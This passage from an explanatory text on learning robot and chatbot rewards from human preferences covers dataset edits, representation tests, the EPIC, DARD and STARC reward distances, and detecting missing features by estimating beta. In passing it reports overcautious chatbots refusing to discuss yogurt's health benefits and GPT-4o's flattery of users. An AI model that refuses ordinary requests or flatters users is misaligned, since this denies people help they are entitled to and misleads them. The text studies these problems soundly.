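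Designers can use the features to edit a dataset. In LMArena, the feature for refusals mostly picked out pairs where one answer properly refused a toxic request and people chose the other. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data got 46.2% of safety questions right, compared with 8.9% before the edit. Random guessing would get 25%. The model's other scores didn't change significantly. But this edit replaces what people chose with what the researchers think they should have chosen, and the researchers can't justify that decision from the data.

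### Testing the representation

The easiest way to test φ itself is to try to recover features that designers already know matter as weighted sums of its numbers, as Bobu and colleagues did with the cup's height and tilt. This needs no new answers from people, but it can't reveal that φ lacks a feature nobody thought to list. A representation can also pass only because the test situations cover too narrow a range. The coaster robot passes perfectly because x equals |x| in every situation it has met. As with probes for values, finding a feature in φ doesn't show that the reward function uses it.

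Designers can ask people which two of three routes are most alike, then check whether the same two are close together in φ. This takes more work, but nobody has to name the features. The coaster robot also passes this check if all three cups end up on the laptop's side. It would fail if one cup stopped 20 centimetres before the coaster and another 20 centimetres beyond it. The owner might call these equally bad and therefore alike, but φ puts them 40 centimetres apart. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the robot can tell which routes are good.

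Designers can also hold back all the data from some people and some tasks, instead of individual answers. If the representation still makes it easy to learn a neighbour's preferences, or preferences about carrying soup, it probably isn't tailored to one owner or one cup. The test is less useful when the held-back cases are too similar. If ten neighbours all start the robot beside the laptop, the test won't reveal the problem with the coaster, and averaging their results can hide a poor result for the one who minds about the rug.

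A more direct test is to change one feature, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the score responds as it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with rewritten chatbot answers. Tien and colleagues calculated how much a robot's learned score changes when each input changes slightly. The reward function for their reaching robot penalised effort in one joint but rewarded it in another, when it should have penalised both.

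The same robot spun because joint speed had a small positive weight, so designers need to test each feature over the whole range the robot can reach. Moving the cup from 20 centimetres before the coaster to 10 correctly raises the coaster robot's score from −20 to −10. The score wrongly keeps rising after the cup passes the coaster, but testers will see this only if they move the cup that far. They also need to change several features together to test a combination, such as the scratching task's requirement for contact, movement and gentle pressure all at once.

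### Letting the robot optimise its reward

The check that takes the most resources is to train a robot on the learned reward function and have people judge what it does, preferably in simulation first. This can expose problems beyond the coaster that nobody suspected, because a planner searches for high scores wherever they are.

| Where the cup ends up | Learned score, −x | Owner's score, −\|x\| |
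|---|---|---|
| 20 cm before the coaster | −20 | −20 |
| On the coaster | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm beyond the coaster | 20 | −20 |
| At the edge of the table | 30 | −30 |

The robot carries the cup straight over the coaster and leaves the cup at the edge of the table. Anyone watching can see the mistake, although the representation passed every earlier check that used only positions on the laptop's side.

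Bad behaviour can come from a bad reward function or from training that failed to find a high-scoring route. Designers can tell which by checking whether the learned function scores the bad behaviour above a good example, as Tien and colleagues did with the feeding robot. In the coaster example, the function gives the table's edge 30 and the coaster 0, so the reward function is at fault.

A system that has learned the wrong preferences can still behave well in a test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A, as the user wants, so the test doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the robot goes to C, the user's worst option. People can also approve of behaviour that is bad for them, as many users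 did with GPT-4o's flattery.

Human judges are slow, so researchers sometimes use a separate reward model instead. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes chatbots trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness, which refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a separate one not used in training gave them negative scores. This check works only if the two models don't share the same mistake, and another reward model trained on the coaster data would probably give the table's edge a high score.

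### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If designers know the true reward function, they can compare the learned one with it directly, without training a robot. Subtracting one set of scores from the other won't do, because potential shaping can change every score without changing the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues therefore introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which first puts each reward function into a standard form:

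C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · M

Here m(s) is the average reward for steps that start in state s, over all actions and all states where the step might end. M also averages over all starting states. When shaping adds a potential to a step's reward, it also changes these averages, and the two changes cancel. The earlier kitchen and desk example shows this, with a discount factor of 0.9 and equal weight on every step.

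| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen to desk | 1 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Stay at the desk | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Desk to kitchen | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have a correlation of −0.57, as if they described people with fairly opposite wishes. In standard form they are identical. EPIC then measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance:

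EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Using a correlation also cancels constant shifts and positive rescaling.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret from optimising the learned function:

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

‖R‖ measures the typical size of the rewards. K depends on how well the sample of steps used for the comparison covers the steps that optimised robots would take. It is 1 at best and grows if the sample contains few of those steps. Even with K at 1 and γ at 0.9, the multiplier is 160 times ‖R‖, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is very small.

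The choice of sample can change the result completely. The EPIC distance between −x and −|x| is 0 if the sample contains only positions before the coaster, 0.19 if positions are spread evenly from the table's edge to 100 centimetres before the coaster, and 1 if all positions are beyond the coaster. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in experiments. Compared with reward functions learned from perfect preferences, those learned from noisy ones were closer to the true reward on the training data but farther from it on the situations that optimised robots reached.

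EPIC's averages cover a wide range of steps, including some that can't happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function may score these impossible steps inaccurately because its training data didn't include them. The paper's alternative, DARD, averages over steps that are possible in the environment.

EPIC also doesn't cancel S′-redistribution, the ambiguity about chance outcomes. The vending machine gives coffee or tea with equal probability. Suppose that not pressing the button scores 0, one person scores coffee at 101 and tea at −99, and another scores them at 99 and −101. EPIC treats their scores as nearly identical, but pressing the button has an expected score of 1 for the first person and −1 for the second, so only the first should press it.

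Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, solve this by replacing each reward with its average over the possible outcomes of the action. One version of their standard form is

c(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γ · V(s′)]

where V(s) is the total reward that someone acting at random would expect from state s. The method then divides each reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank every way of behaving in the same order. It also gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst possible regret, relative to the gap between the best and worst behaviour. A small distance therefore guarantees that little can go wrong, and a large one means that some choice favoured by the learned reward would be costly.

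These guarantees apply to one environment. STARC treats someone who scores both drinks at 1 as equivalent to someone who scores them at 101 and −99, but this equivalence fails if the machine's odds change. EPIC would distinguish between these two people.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimates were less reliable in a continuous task with a robot arm. Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, when the distance should have been 0. For the exact opposite of the true reward, they estimated 1.71. These estimates ranked the reward functions correctly, but the 0.90 would not have shown that the learned function was safe.

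Computing any of these distances requires a second reward function, and nobody has the true one for real people. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data, or comparing many learned reward functions and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is some evidence if the functions come from different data and methods, but ten functions learned from routes that stop at the coaster could all agree on −x.

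### Noticing that a feature is missing

No set of tests will include everything an owner might care about, so a robot also needs to detect problems during use. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot does this by estimating β, the number that sets how reliably a person picks better options. It estimates β together with the reward function instead of fixing β in advance. The estimate falls if no reward function built on the robot's features makes the person's behaviour look sensible.

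For example, suppose the owner can take four routes. The robot considers it equally likely that they prefer the first, second or third, and has no hypothesis in which they prefer the fourth. With a high β, the owner takes their preferred route with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. With β at 0, they take each route with probability 0.25. If the robot starts with even odds between these two values of β, and the owner takes one of the first three routes, the probability of a high β rises to 0.57. If the owner takes the fourth route, it falls to 0.04.

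Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people were avoiding the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right reward function. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low for every reward function because the robot had no feature for that distance.

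The method can make the robot confident in a wrong feature or doubtful of a right one. From a different starting position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the goal was to avoid the laptop. In another task, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's height along the whole route, so the ideal route dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations gave the right answer.

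A correction during the task needs a quicker calculation. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect on its features, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent one, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose the smallest push that would have lowered the cup by the same amount is straight down with strength 3. An actual push of strength 3.1 gives a β about 26 times as high as a push of strength 5. Someone who pushed with strength 5 was probably trying to change something else, such as the tilt of the cup.

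### Is it a missing feature or a mistake?

A low β doesn't show why the behaviour was hard to explain. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, note that the owner may care about something the robot doesn't represent, or may just be inexperienced at guiding the arm. The robot may also represent the right feature badly, in which case it needs more examples of that feature rather than a new feature. Training several networks the same way and checking whether they disagree can also reveal a problem, but it doesn't identify the cause either.

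More data can help. In the example with four routes, an owner who takes the same favoured route three times and the fourth route once leaves the probability of a high β at 0.44. If they take the fourth route every time, or each of the four routes once, it falls almost to 0. The robot can't tell these last two owners apart by β alone, but the pattern of their choices helps, because someone who keeps taking the same unexplained route probably has a reason. However, a robot in the middle of a task may have only one push to learn from.

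Bobu and colleagues argue that what the robot should do next depends on the situation. If it is working with the person, it can stop and ask what they meant. If it is doing a task by itself and gets an occasional push that it can't explain, it can carry on without learning from the push, or it can learn from the push in proportion to its confidence. Asking about every slip would be tiresome, but the robot will never find out about the missing feature if it ignores every unexplained push.

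In a second study with 12 people, Bobu and colleagues compared a cautious robot, which learned from each push in proportion to its confidence, with one that learned fully from every push. The cautious robot ended up closer to the intended behaviour when it lacked the feature people were trying to correct (p = 0.001). The two didn't differ significantly when they had the feature, so caution didn't noticeably slow learning. Participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. We would expect this because ignoring a misleading push prevents a new mistake but doesn't teach the robot what the person meant.

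The coaster robot could discover its problem in this way. When it carries the cup towards the edge of the table, the owner pushes the cup back towards the coaster, which increases x. The robot can easily explain the push alone as a wish for a larger x, but all the earlier demonstrations favoured a smaller x, and no single weight on x explains both. If the robot keeps those demonstrations and considers them together with the push, its confidence falls, and it has reason to stop and ask before it lets go of the cup.
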